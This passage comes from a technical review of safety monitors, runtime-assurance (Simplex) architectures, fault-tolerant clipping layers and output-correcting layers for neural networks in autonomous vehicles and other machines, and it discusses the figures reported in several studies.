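The researchers excluded the conditions in those two clouds from the design domain and tested the monitor on the remaining 87% of 2,626 further images. They compared it with random alarms and with three standard learning methods, both for any missed object and for hazardous misses, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead:

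| Monitor | Safety gain, any miss | Availability cost, any miss | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Availability cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

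Salvi and colleagues' fuzzy monitor kept the detector available because it rarely raised an alarm, but the figures do not support their conclusion that it also improved safety. It had the lowest safety gain of all, lower than random alarms, and caught none of the hazardous misses. The researchers attribute the low gain to the restricted design domain, which they say left little to improve, but the detector still missed something in about 41% of the images inside that domain.

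The test results should be read with caution for two reasons. Only about 11 images contained a hazardous miss, so a monitor that catches 20% of such misses would catch none in about 1 in 12 tests of this size. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor, but for any missed object the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so the monitors may not all have been scored on the same images. Apart from catching errors, the readable rules may still help in deciding where a system should operate.

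Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use driving conditions in another way. Their method raises no alarm for single images. It estimates how well a detector performs in each situation, such as rain at night, and how much evidence supports the estimate. The estimate starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps it away from 0% and 100% when data are scarce:

estimated recall = (people found + 1) ÷ (people found + people missed + 2)

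Recall is the share of people in the images that the detector finds. The researchers applied the method to a recent object detector on a public set of driving images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

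The detector finds only about a quarter of the people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the overall figure does not show. A vehicle with these estimates could slow down, or stop using the detector, when it enters such conditions. The fog estimate is rough because it is based on 22 people, some of whom may have appeared in the same image.

The vehicle also has to recognise which situation it is in. When the vehicle is unsure, the method divides each result among the possible situations, so a miss might count as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Herd and colleagues found that mistakenly assigning clear-day results to fog quickly makes the fog estimate too optimistic. With the counts in the table, misplacing 1% of the clear-day results would double the fog estimate to about 0.51.

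The table also shows the limits of monitoring conditions. Fog at dawn or dusk accounts for 17 of the 8,549 misses (0.2%), while clear daylight accounts for 1,484. Stopping the vehicle in all such fog would protect people who are in particular danger there, but it would barely reduce the total number of misses.

### Adelard's verdict and the evidence for self-monitors

The consultancy Adelard concludes that, at present, monitors "should not be heavily relied upon" to detect out-of-distribution errors, because such a monitor has to learn from the training data what counts as familiar and is therefore as hard to assure as the network it protects. The training data must also have the same distribution as the inputs in service, and some methods reduce accuracy to improve detection. Adelard recommends making the AI more robust and studying the consequences of these errors in the hazard analysis.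 Designers can also narrow the design domain to conditions that simple instruments can check, or change the surroundings, for example by installing lights so that a camera always has enough light.

Adelard reaches a similar verdict on health monitors, which use confidence or other internal values. They are nearly always part of the AI component or dependent on its outputs, so they inherit its weaknesses. Adelard regards a confidence value as an approximation at best, which engineers should not read as a probability or use in reliability calculations. Conformal prediction is a partial exception because it yields a valid probability, but only for sets of answers, on average, and while exchangeability holds.

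An experiment by Guerin and colleagues supports the point about inherited weaknesses. They fitted the same type of anomaly detector to the internal features of an image classifier and to those of an autoencoder, a separate network trained to compress and reproduce images. Some of the test photographs had altered lighting. Their figures imply that the detector based on the classifier's features caught 23% of the classifier's errors and also rejected 23% of its correct answers, which is no better than chance. The detector based on the autoencoder's features caught 57% of the errors and rejected 45% of the correct answers.

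Other results are more encouraging. The first gate in the Barcelona road-sign cascade, a self-monitor, stopped 4,038 of the classifier's 4,738 errors (85%) but also rejected 16% of the correct answers. The box monitor caught an average of 77% of errors across all 54 tests by Guérin and colleagues. These are risk-reduction factors of about 7 and 4, and both monitors clearly do better than random alarms. But the Barcelona classifier was very weak, and the 54 tests included many altered or unfamiliar images, so these results may not carry over to a good network in service.

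Adelard's caution therefore seems right for anyone who has to claim a large reduction, but a monitor that works and takes few resources is still worth including. The freight train needed a reduction by a factor of about 33,000. If a self-monitor on the train performed as well as the Barcelona gate, other controls would still have to supply a factor of nearly 5,000, and at 10 images per second the monitor would raise more than one false alarm every second.

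## Independent checkers and fallback controllers

An independent checker uses its own sensors and simpler software, so it avoids many of the weaknesses that a self-monitor inherits from the network. Engineers usually build one into a Simplex architecture, also called runtime assurance, which they first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

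- The high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally runs the machine, but nobody relies on it for safety.
- The safe controller is simple enough to verify and can bring the machine out of danger, often just by stopping it.
- The safety monitor decides which of the two controls the machine.

The safe controller does not have to match the network's abilities, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a car's network has to navigate a city, while its safe controller may only have to brake.

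The monitor also has to keep working when the network's software crashes. Nesti and colleagues run the network under Linux, and the monitor and safe controller under a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, isolates the two systems from each other. The monitor can then switch to the safe controller when the network's output is late, just as it does when the output is wrong. A fault in the shared chip could still disable both systems.

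### The switching condition

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Take a vehicle that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. During the reaction time t it covers a distance of v × t. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a, which takes v ÷ a seconds at an average speed of v ÷ 2. Adding the two distances gives:

distance needed = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

The reaction time includes every delay before full braking, such as the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation and the build-up of brake pressure. For a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s²:

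- Reaction: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m
- Braking: 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m
- Latest safe switch: 50 m from the obstacle

The same formula shows what happens if the monitor switches at another distance or the road is wet:

| Distance at the switch | Deceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 m/s² | Stops 50 m short |
| 50 m | 5 m/s² | Stops just in time |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 36 km/h |
| 50 m | 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | Hits the obstacle at 51 km/h |

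The guarantee fails if the switch comes only 10 m late or if an assumption about the road is wrong. Switching at 100 m is safe, but it takes away 2.5 seconds in which the network could have changed lanes and driven on. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues warn in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* that an overcautious monitor can make the neural controller useless. A designer therefore has to estimate how much of the time the safe controller will be in charge.

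Early detection also gives the safe controller more options. Biondi and colleagues propose running a copy of the neural controller in a simulation of the machine to detect dangerous actions before they happen. The safe controller might then keep the machine working at a reduced level, whereas a late alarm may leave time only to stop it. The simulation needs an accurate physical model and a second run of the network.

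Other machines need different switching conditions. For a balancing pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculate a region of attraction, the set of positions and speeds from which the safe controller is certain to restore balance. The monitor switches to that controller before the pendulum leaves the region. An alternative, reachability analysis, calculates every state the machine could reach from its present one, but this can take too much computation for real-time use. For their second test machine, a small rover, they use a simpler safety envelope that limits its speed and how close it can get to obstacles.

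The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it used the same boundary for taking control and returning it, a machine near that boundary could switch between controllers many times a second and become unstable. A common remedy is hysteresis, where the monitor returns control only once the machine is well inside the safe region.

### How the checker perceives obstacles

The switching condition depends on the distance to the obstacle, which a sensor and software have to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that a conventional navigation system is enough to check that a drone stays inside a geofence, but a checker on a self-driving car needs to know where the other road users are. If the checker relies on the network's own list of objects, and a pedestrian is missing from that list, it will approve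 a plan to drive into the pedestrian.

Separate sensors are the obvious answer, but some researchers object that a monitor's perception will surely be less capable than the main system's. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, report this objection and set out what aviation practice would require. Development assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E. Designers might build the monitor, switch and backup to level A and the network to level C, on three conditions:

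- The network itself reaches level C.
- The monitor detects every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network can disable the monitor.

Isolation can meet the third condition, but Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two for a neural network. The second is especially hard because many of the inputs that make a network fail are unforeseen, so nobody can write a specification for detecting them. This problem is smaller if the checker only has to detect one kind of failure.

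### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a checker that only detects whether the network has missed a solid obstacle in the vehicle's path. The checker does not classify objects, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing whether it is a truck or a pedestrian. Missed or ignored obstacles contributed to all four fatal crashes of automated vehicles for which the researchers found public investigation reports.

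The checker uses a geometric program without machine learning and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams stacked one above another. The program starts with the lowest beam in each direction, which it assumes hits the road, and calculates the slope from each measured point to the next. It treats a change in slope of more than 10° as an obstacle. If two successive beams hit an upright surface, the program always detects it, because the slope rises from 0° on the road to 90° on the surface in two steps, and at least one of them must be 45° or more.

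From this geometry, Bansal and colleagues calculate the distance at which the program is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a stopping distance D. Solving the switching condition for speed then gives the highest speed at which the guarantee holds:

safe speed = √((a × t)² + 2 × a × D) − a × t

In their simulation, the car decelerates at 7.5 m/s² with a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle is the rear of another car, 0.75 m high. The safe speed is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The car needs only 21 m to stop at that speed, although the lidar has a range of 100 m. The 0.01-second delay is optimistic, since the program alone takes 0.04 seconds on a small vehicle computer. If the lidar scanned the road only twice a second, detecting an obstacle might take another 0.5 seconds, and the safe speed would fall to 52 km/h.

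While the car drives, the checker compares the obstacles it detects with the network's list. It brakes if the list is missing an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping. If the network has detected a pedestrian but misjudges where the pedestrian is going, the checker does not intervene.

The researchers tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, the automatic comparison counted 163 (2.2%) as missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split in two, which left no real misses. This is encouraging, but the same vehicle can appear in many successive scans, so the test covered far fewer than 7,565 independent obstacles.

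In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from a distance of 10 to 100 m. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the network's output. Below the safe speed, outcomes with the checker were the same as with immediate braking. Collisions were still possible, because a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop and will hit an obstacle 10 m away. Above the safe speed, the checker prevented fewer collisions than immediate braking.

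The guarantee has several conditions:

- The obstacle is stationary or moving away. A pedestrian who steps into the road is not covered.
- It is tall enough and wide enough. The simulated lidar takes one sample per degree, so an obstacle 21 m away has to be about 37 cm wide.
- The laser beams return to the sensor, which they may not do from glass or very dark surfaces, or in smoke.
- The proof covers only the step that separates road from obstacles, not the later steps that group the points and filter out noise.

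Haze and fog also lower the safe speed. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's range would fall to 10 m and its safe speed to 44 km/h. In dense fog, the range would fall to 1 m, but the lowest beam meets the road 3.9 m from the sensor. The program would then have no road point to start from, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

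The freight train's braking limits what the method can do. At a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², a checker that could detect every obstacle at 100 m would protect the train only up to 36 km/h.

### Synergistic Simplex

A checker of this kind can also brake unnecessarily because it has no information about lanes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the lost performance by letting the checker and the network exchange information.

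The first link runs from the checker to the network. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the checker sends back the constraint that the action violates, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The network then calculates a new action, which the system uses if it passes the check. The system brakes only if the new action also fails, so the network can at worst cause a delay.

The second link is riskier because it runs from the network to the checker, which uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. The researchers prove that the original guarantee still holds if the network's obstacle detector is the only part that fails. They do not let the checker use anything the detector depends on, because one error could then affect both.

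They tested the second link in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each system and each position of an obstacle that the network had missed:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

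The original checker prevented every collision but stopped the car in nine runs where there was no danger. Adding lane information reduced these needless stops to three. Each run ended once the car had stopped, so a needless stop would matter less for a real car that could drive on afterwards. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most research on runtime assurance for driving checks for collisions but not for whether the vehicle can still complete its trip, so it does not measure the effect of needless stops.

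When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither checker let the car finish. The first link might have helped, but this network could not accept constraints. The researchers therefore tested that link in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early enough. They have not yet tested both links together.

The weak point is the assumption that lane detection is correct. In the simulation, one network produced both the lane boundaries and the list of obstacles from the same camera and lidar, so glare or a fault in a shared layer could corrupt both. The researchers count the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output, but this does not stop them from failing together. Their own formulas show what such a double failure could cost. Suppose a lane error causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the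 time if nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads the checker 50% of the time (all invented figures). If both functions fail, the chance of an accident is:

- Network alone: 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 92%
- Perception Simplex: 20%
- Synergistic Simplex: 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 56%

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that is true only if double failures are rare or lane errors seldom mislead the checker. If lane errors always misled it, the car would be no safer in a double failure than it would be without a checker.

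### Limiting trust in learned checkers

A designer can also give the checker its own neural network, but Bloomfield and Rushby see a dilemma in this choice. Checkers without machine learning are easier to verify, but they intervene crudely and cover only some hazards. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the automatic emergency brakes on current cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against side-on collisions at intersections. A learned checker could detect more hazards sooner and intervene more gently, but nobody knows how to verify its perception to the required standard.

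They illustrate the difficulty of learned perception with the 2018 Arizona crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other", to bicycle, to unknown and back to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. More sensors do not help if the software combines their results badly.

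Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to use learned perception in a checker without depending on it for the final guarantee. One is to give the checker a simpler picture of the road, in which every object is a solid box with a generous margin. The checker might use different sensors from the main system, or the same sensors with different software. This should improve safety, but differences between the two pictures will sometimes cause false alarms.

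Another approach is to merge both pictures into one model of the surroundings and use it to predict the next sensor readings. A large prediction error counts as a surprise. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes from the readings, for example, the system can consider that an undetected white truck might be hiding it, and slow down.

Their most practical proposal copies the three layers of control used in nuclear power stations. The operating system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. On a car, the first two layers could use machine learning, while the third would be a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the main network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The middle layer, which detects only an unknown obstruction, could change lanes before the emergency brake has to act. The safety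 argument depends on the brake, and the middle layer only has to keep emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable.

The last layer can also consist of several conventional checkers, each for a narrow set of conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD (operational design domain). One checker might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and another might use longer-range cameras and speed control on a highway. A separate component has to recognise the current conditions and choose the right checker, and a wrong choice could leave the vehicle unprotected. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the conditions and choosing a checker may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

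### When a better network weakens the monitor

A layered design suggests an attractive shortcut for testing. Engineers could measure the monitor's coverage once, measure the network's crash rate after each round of training, and multiply:

crash rate of the vehicle = crash rate of the network × (1 − coverage)

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether coverage stays the same as the network learns. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. A separate monitor without machine learning used lidar to track objects ahead and braked if the car was about to hit one.

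Each version of the network drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, 600 at each of four traffic levels. A trip ended at the destination or the first crash. The researchers recorded the network's actions and replayed the same trips with the monitor running. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm would have slowed the car and changed the events that followed. Coverage is the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

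| Traffic | Measure | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | Crashes per km, network alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Crashes per km, network alone | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
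| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Crashes per km, network alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| Twice of both | Crashes per km, network alone | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
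| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

The monitor made every version safer. C5, the last version saved before the researchers stopped training early, was safer than C1 both with and without the monitor. Without it, C5 also crashed 26% to 42% less often than C2 at every traffic level, but with it, C5 crashed 4% to 18% more often than C2.

The figures for twice the vehicles show how this can happen:

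- C2 caused 0.69 crashes per km. The monitor prevented 0.52 and missed 0.17.
- C5 caused 0.51 crashes per km. The monitor prevented 0.31 and missed 0.20.

The monitor would have prevented most of the crashes that training eliminated. By itself, eliminating those crashes would lower coverage without making the vehicle less safe. The vehicle became less safe because C5 also caused slightly more crashes that the monitor could not prevent.

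An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed that it still applied to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the 0.174 found in simulation. The same could happen in the three-layer design, where a learned middle layer may handle the easy hazards and leave the hard ones to the emergency brake.

Each figure is based on 600 trips, so the fall in coverage is too large to be chance, though the 4% rise in crashes at the lightest traffic level could be. The study used one monitor, one training run and a car that still crashed about once every 2 or 3 km at its best. Terrosi and colleagues present it as proof that the effect exists and do not claim that it is common. Still, engineers can no longer assume constant coverage in a safety argument, so they have to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

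### Harm from false interventions

Terrosi and colleagues designed their simulation so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. In real traffic, emergency braking can lead to a rear-end collision, which they note is common in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. Their monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At 10 steps per second, this is 2 to 6 steps per minute of driving, though one alarm may span several steps.

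A more complete formula adds the crashes that the monitor causes:

crash rate = h × (1 − c) + f × q

Here h is the network's crash rate, c the monitor's coverage, f the rate of false interventions, and q the chance that a false intervention causes a crash. Let the network cause 10 crashes per million km, and let the monitor prevent 90% of them but brake needlessly once every 10,000 km (again invented figures):

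| Chance that needless braking causes a crash | Crashes per million km | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 6 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the car would crash less often without the monitor. Counting crashes may understate the monitor's benefit, since a collision from behind is often less serious than hitting a pedestrian at full speed. A designer can weight crashes by severity, but still has to estimate q, which depends on how closely other drivers follow.

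More training can also increase false interventions. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a network may learn bold manoeuvres that make the monitor brake halfway through, even though the network would have completed them safely. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the network has to plan for the emergency brake and sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre to avoid triggering it. Changing the monitor's threshold can therefore change how the network should drive, even though the two have separate sensors and software.

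## Layers and tables added to bound or correct outputs

An emergency brake overrides the network completely, even if the network's command was only slightly wrong. An added layer keeps the network in use and changes only the values that break a rule. Engineers can insert one anywhere from the internal activations to the final answer:

| Added layer | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
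| Activation clipping | Cuts internal values back to the range seen in training | Training data that cover the normal range |
| Projection or barrier layer | Moves a command to the nearest permitted one | A model of how the machine responds |
| Self-correcting layer | Reorders the answers if their order breaks a written rule | Rules that software can check from the input |
| Abstaining layer | Withholds an answer that a small change in the input might alter | A limit on how fast the network's scores can change |
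| Exception table | Replaces known wrong answers with stored correct ones | A complete list of inputs and correct answers |

These layers need no sensors of their own, so they cost little, but they also add no new information about the surroundings.

### Clipping activations against bit flips

The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, eight bits hold an exponent that sets the size of the number. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) calculate that flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping one of the seven fraction bits changes a number by at most half its value.

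In the toy braking network, a fast approach at short range gave h₁ = 1.2, h₂ = 0 and a brake command of 0.68. If a fault changes h₂ from 0 to 64, the command becomes 0.48 − 12.8 + 0.2 = −12.12, and the vehicle does not brake. If h₂ never exceeded 0.4 in training, a clipping layer reduces the 64 to 0.4. The command is then 0.60, slightly below the correct 0.68, and the vehicle still brakes.

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, automated the method in a program called Ranger:

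1. Run the network on about 20% of the training data and record the lowest and highest output of each activation function.
2. After each activation function, insert a step that replaces any value outside this range with the nearest limit.
3. Apply the same limits to later operations that cannot produce larger values, such as max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.

The third step catches faults before they spread. In the paper's example, one activation function has a limit of 10 and the next has a limit of 1,000. A fault in the pooling step between them changes a 2 into 1,026. The second activation function would reduce this only to 1,000, whereas a limit on pooling keeps the value from exceeding 10.

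Chen and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in eight networks, with thousands of runs for each. For the steering networks, they counted an output as corrupted if the angle was off by more than a threshold, and averaged the results for thresholds from 15° to 120°:

| Network | Faults that corrupted the output | With clipping | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34 |
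| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% | 51 |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8 |

In one run, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and clipping brought it back to 156.91°. The Dave network benefited much less from clipping because its last step calculates an angle in radians with a function that magnifies small errors. A version retrained to output degrees did better.

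Clipping did not reduce any network's accuracy when there were no faults. In one large classifier, normal values exceeded the limits in 5 of 50,000 cases. Clipping increased the amount of arithmetic by an average of 0.53% and raised the mean running time from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

These results apply to one bit flip at a time, and only in the processor, because the researchers assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory. They also left out faults in the last layer, where clipping does little because the values are the output scores. Duplicating that small layer would protect it with little overhead.

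If 1,000 bit flips per billion hours reached the calculation (a rate invented for illustration), an average classifier would give 149 corrupted outputs without clipping and about 4 with it. Chen and colleagues cite an ISO 26262 limit of 10 failures per billion hours, so clipping could determine whether the hardware meets its target. But clipping would not reduce the 4% of obstacles that a detection channel on the freight train misses when its hardware works perfectly.

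Range limits can also detect faults. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), they caught more than 99% of the faults that would have corrupted an image classifier's output. The two best methods of replacing the out-of-range values left at most 1% of outputs corrupted, a reduction by a factor of more than 38. Serious and minor confusions between vehicle types fell in the same proportion, so the confusions that remained were no more likely to be serious than before.

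A clipping layer can't catch a wrong value that is inside the normal range. If a fault changes h₁ in the braking example from 1.2 to 0.1, the command drops from 0.68 to 0.24, and both values stay within their limits. RangeGuard, a design for memory controllers, can correct some of these errors. It divides the possible values into numbered ranges and, for every 256 bits of data, stores 16 check bits calculated from the range numbers. When the processor reads the data, the controller recalculates the range numbers and uses the check bits to find any that have changed. It then replaces the damaged value with a typical value from the original range. With ranges of 0–2, 2–4, 4–8 and above 8, if a fault turns 5.3 into 0.3, the controller replaces the 0.3 with 4.

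RangeGuard can correct up to 64 flipped bits per block if they lie in two 32-bit sections. According to Ko and colleagues, conventional codes with the same number of check bits correct at most 8. This matters because faults that affect many bits are no longer rare in the stacked memory of AI processors. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 processors, in which memory errors that the existing codes could not correct interrupted the work 72 times, or once every 18 hours.

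Language models are especially vulnerable to flipped bits. In simulations, two of them lost accuracy at bit-error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than an image classifier did, and a single flipped exponent bit could reduce the smaller one's accuracy to chance. A designer who switches from an image network to one built like a language model therefore can't assume that hardware faults will do as little harm. With RangeGuard, the smaller language model still worked well when one bit in a million was flipped.

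### Projecting a command onto a safe set

Many safety limits on a machine's commands have the form a·u ≤ b. Here u is the list of commands, a is a list of weights, b is the limit, and a·u is the sum of each command times its weight. If the network's command exceeds the limit, a projection layer replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't:

u* = u − max(0, (a·u − b) ÷ (a·a)) × a

For example, two motors share a power supply that can deliver a total of 1. The network commands u = (1, 0.5), so a = (1, 1) and b = 1:

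- Excess: a·u − b = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5
- Correction: 0.5 ÷ (a·a) = 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25
- Safe command: (1 − 0.25, 0.5 − 0.25) = (0.75, 0.25)

If a command already meets the limit, the layer leaves it unchanged. The calculation is only a few multiplications, so it takes almost no time. However, the nearest command isn't always the least disruptive. If these motors drive the left and right wheels, the ratio between them goes from 2:1 to 3:1, and the vehicle turns more sharply than the network commanded. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving some changes more weight than others when they measure distance.

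A power limit applies to the command itself, but many other limits apply to its consequences, such as the temperature in a data centre. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use a small network to predict those consequences one step ahead:

next value ≈ current value + g·u

The prediction network calculates the weights g from the machine's current state. The limit then has the same form as before, with a = g and b = limit − current value. Suppose a server room is at 24°C, its limit is 25°C, and the network predicts a rise of 2°C per unit of load. The layer then caps the load at (25 − 24) ÷ 2 = 0.5 units.

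The researchers tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a network learned by trial and error to steer a ball or a spaceship without touching the walls. They had trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions. The layer prevented every violation in all ten repetitions of each task, including those early in training, when the main network's actions were still random. Penalising the network for getting close to a wall did not prevent violations.

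This result is good, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The correction always satisfies the predicted limit, but the prediction may be wrong. In the tests, small prediction errors did no harm because the layer aimed to keep the ball between 0.1 and 0.9, a safety margin inside the allowed range of 0 to 1. Prediction accuracy was also a poor guide to the layer's quality. One set of training data gave more accurate predictions but a worse layer, because its actions were less varied.

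The simple formula can also fail when two limits apply at once. Suppose the first motor in the example also has its own limit of 0.7. Dalal and colleagues assume that only one limit matters at a time, so their rule applies only the larger of the two corrections. This gives (0.7, 0.5), which exceeds the shared power limit by 0.2. The nearest command that meets both limits is (0.7, 0.3). Finding the nearest command in the general case requires an optimisation program, which takes longer to run than the formula.

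### Barrier functions

Predicting one step ahead is not enough for a train that needs hundreds of metres to stop. A control barrier function, B, takes the longer future into account by giving each state of the machine a number, which is negative for every unsafe state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the condition that the command has to meet while B is zero or more:

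rate of change of B + α(B) ≥ 0

The function α is zero when B is zero and increases with B, so B can fall quickly while it is large but cannot fall further once it reaches zero. This prevents the machine from ever entering an unsafe state.

For a train approaching a stationary obstacle, B can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Take a speed v of 20 m/s and a maximum braking rate of 0.5 m/s², which give a stopping distance of 400 m. With α(B) = 0.1 × B, the condition becomes:

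acceleration ≤ 0.5 × (0.1 × B ÷ v − 1)

| Distance to obstacle | B | Highest permitted acceleration at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 600 m | 1 m/s² |
| 600 m | 200 m | 0 |
| 500 m | 100 m | −0.25 m/s² |
| 400 m | 0 | −0.5 m/s² (full braking) |

A barrier layer projects the network's command onto this limit. At 600 m, the layer stops the train from speeding up, and it then makes the train brake harder as the train gets closer. A checker that switches to a separate controller at the last safe moment would do nothing until 400 m and then apply full braking.

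The proof depends entirely on the model of the machine. On slippery rails that halve the braking rate, the train needs 800 m to stop, and the layer acts too late. The layer also requires the distance to the obstacle, so it cannot help if the detector misses the obstacle.

For complicated machines, engineers can train a second network to act as B, but they must then prove that it meets the condition. Checking every possible state soon becomes impractical, since a grid with 100 steps in each of six dimensions has 10¹² points. Henzinger and colleagues instead check the condition while the machine runs, and only for the states it could reach in the next few seconds. If the monitor observes the machine every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 3 seconds, each check must cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. When a check fails, the monitor issues a warning that can activate the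 fallback. The method, which they tried on a satellite rendezvous, requires a reliable way to calculate which states the machine could reach.

### Self-correcting output layers

A classifier scores a fixed set of answers, so its output cannot be corrected by adjusting a command slightly. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) add a layer that reorders the answers when their order breaks a written rule. Their main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses between "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre is necessary) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

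Each rule combines a condition on the input with a requirement on the scores. Under one rule, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when an aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4° of straight ahead, and approaching at high speed. Suppose that in this situation the network gives "clear of conflict" 5, a weak left turn 3, and the other turns less. The layer detects that the input meets the condition and the scores break the rule, so it could swap the top two and put the weak left turn first.

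Leino and colleagues prove that with their added layer, the output satisfies all the rules on every input for which the rules don't contradict each other. When the rules conflict, the layer gives no answer. It keeps the network's top-ranked answer whenever the rules allow it, so it cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one unless a rule forbids the correct answer. In their tests, the layer added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds. This time depends on the rules and the number of possible answers, not on the size of the network.

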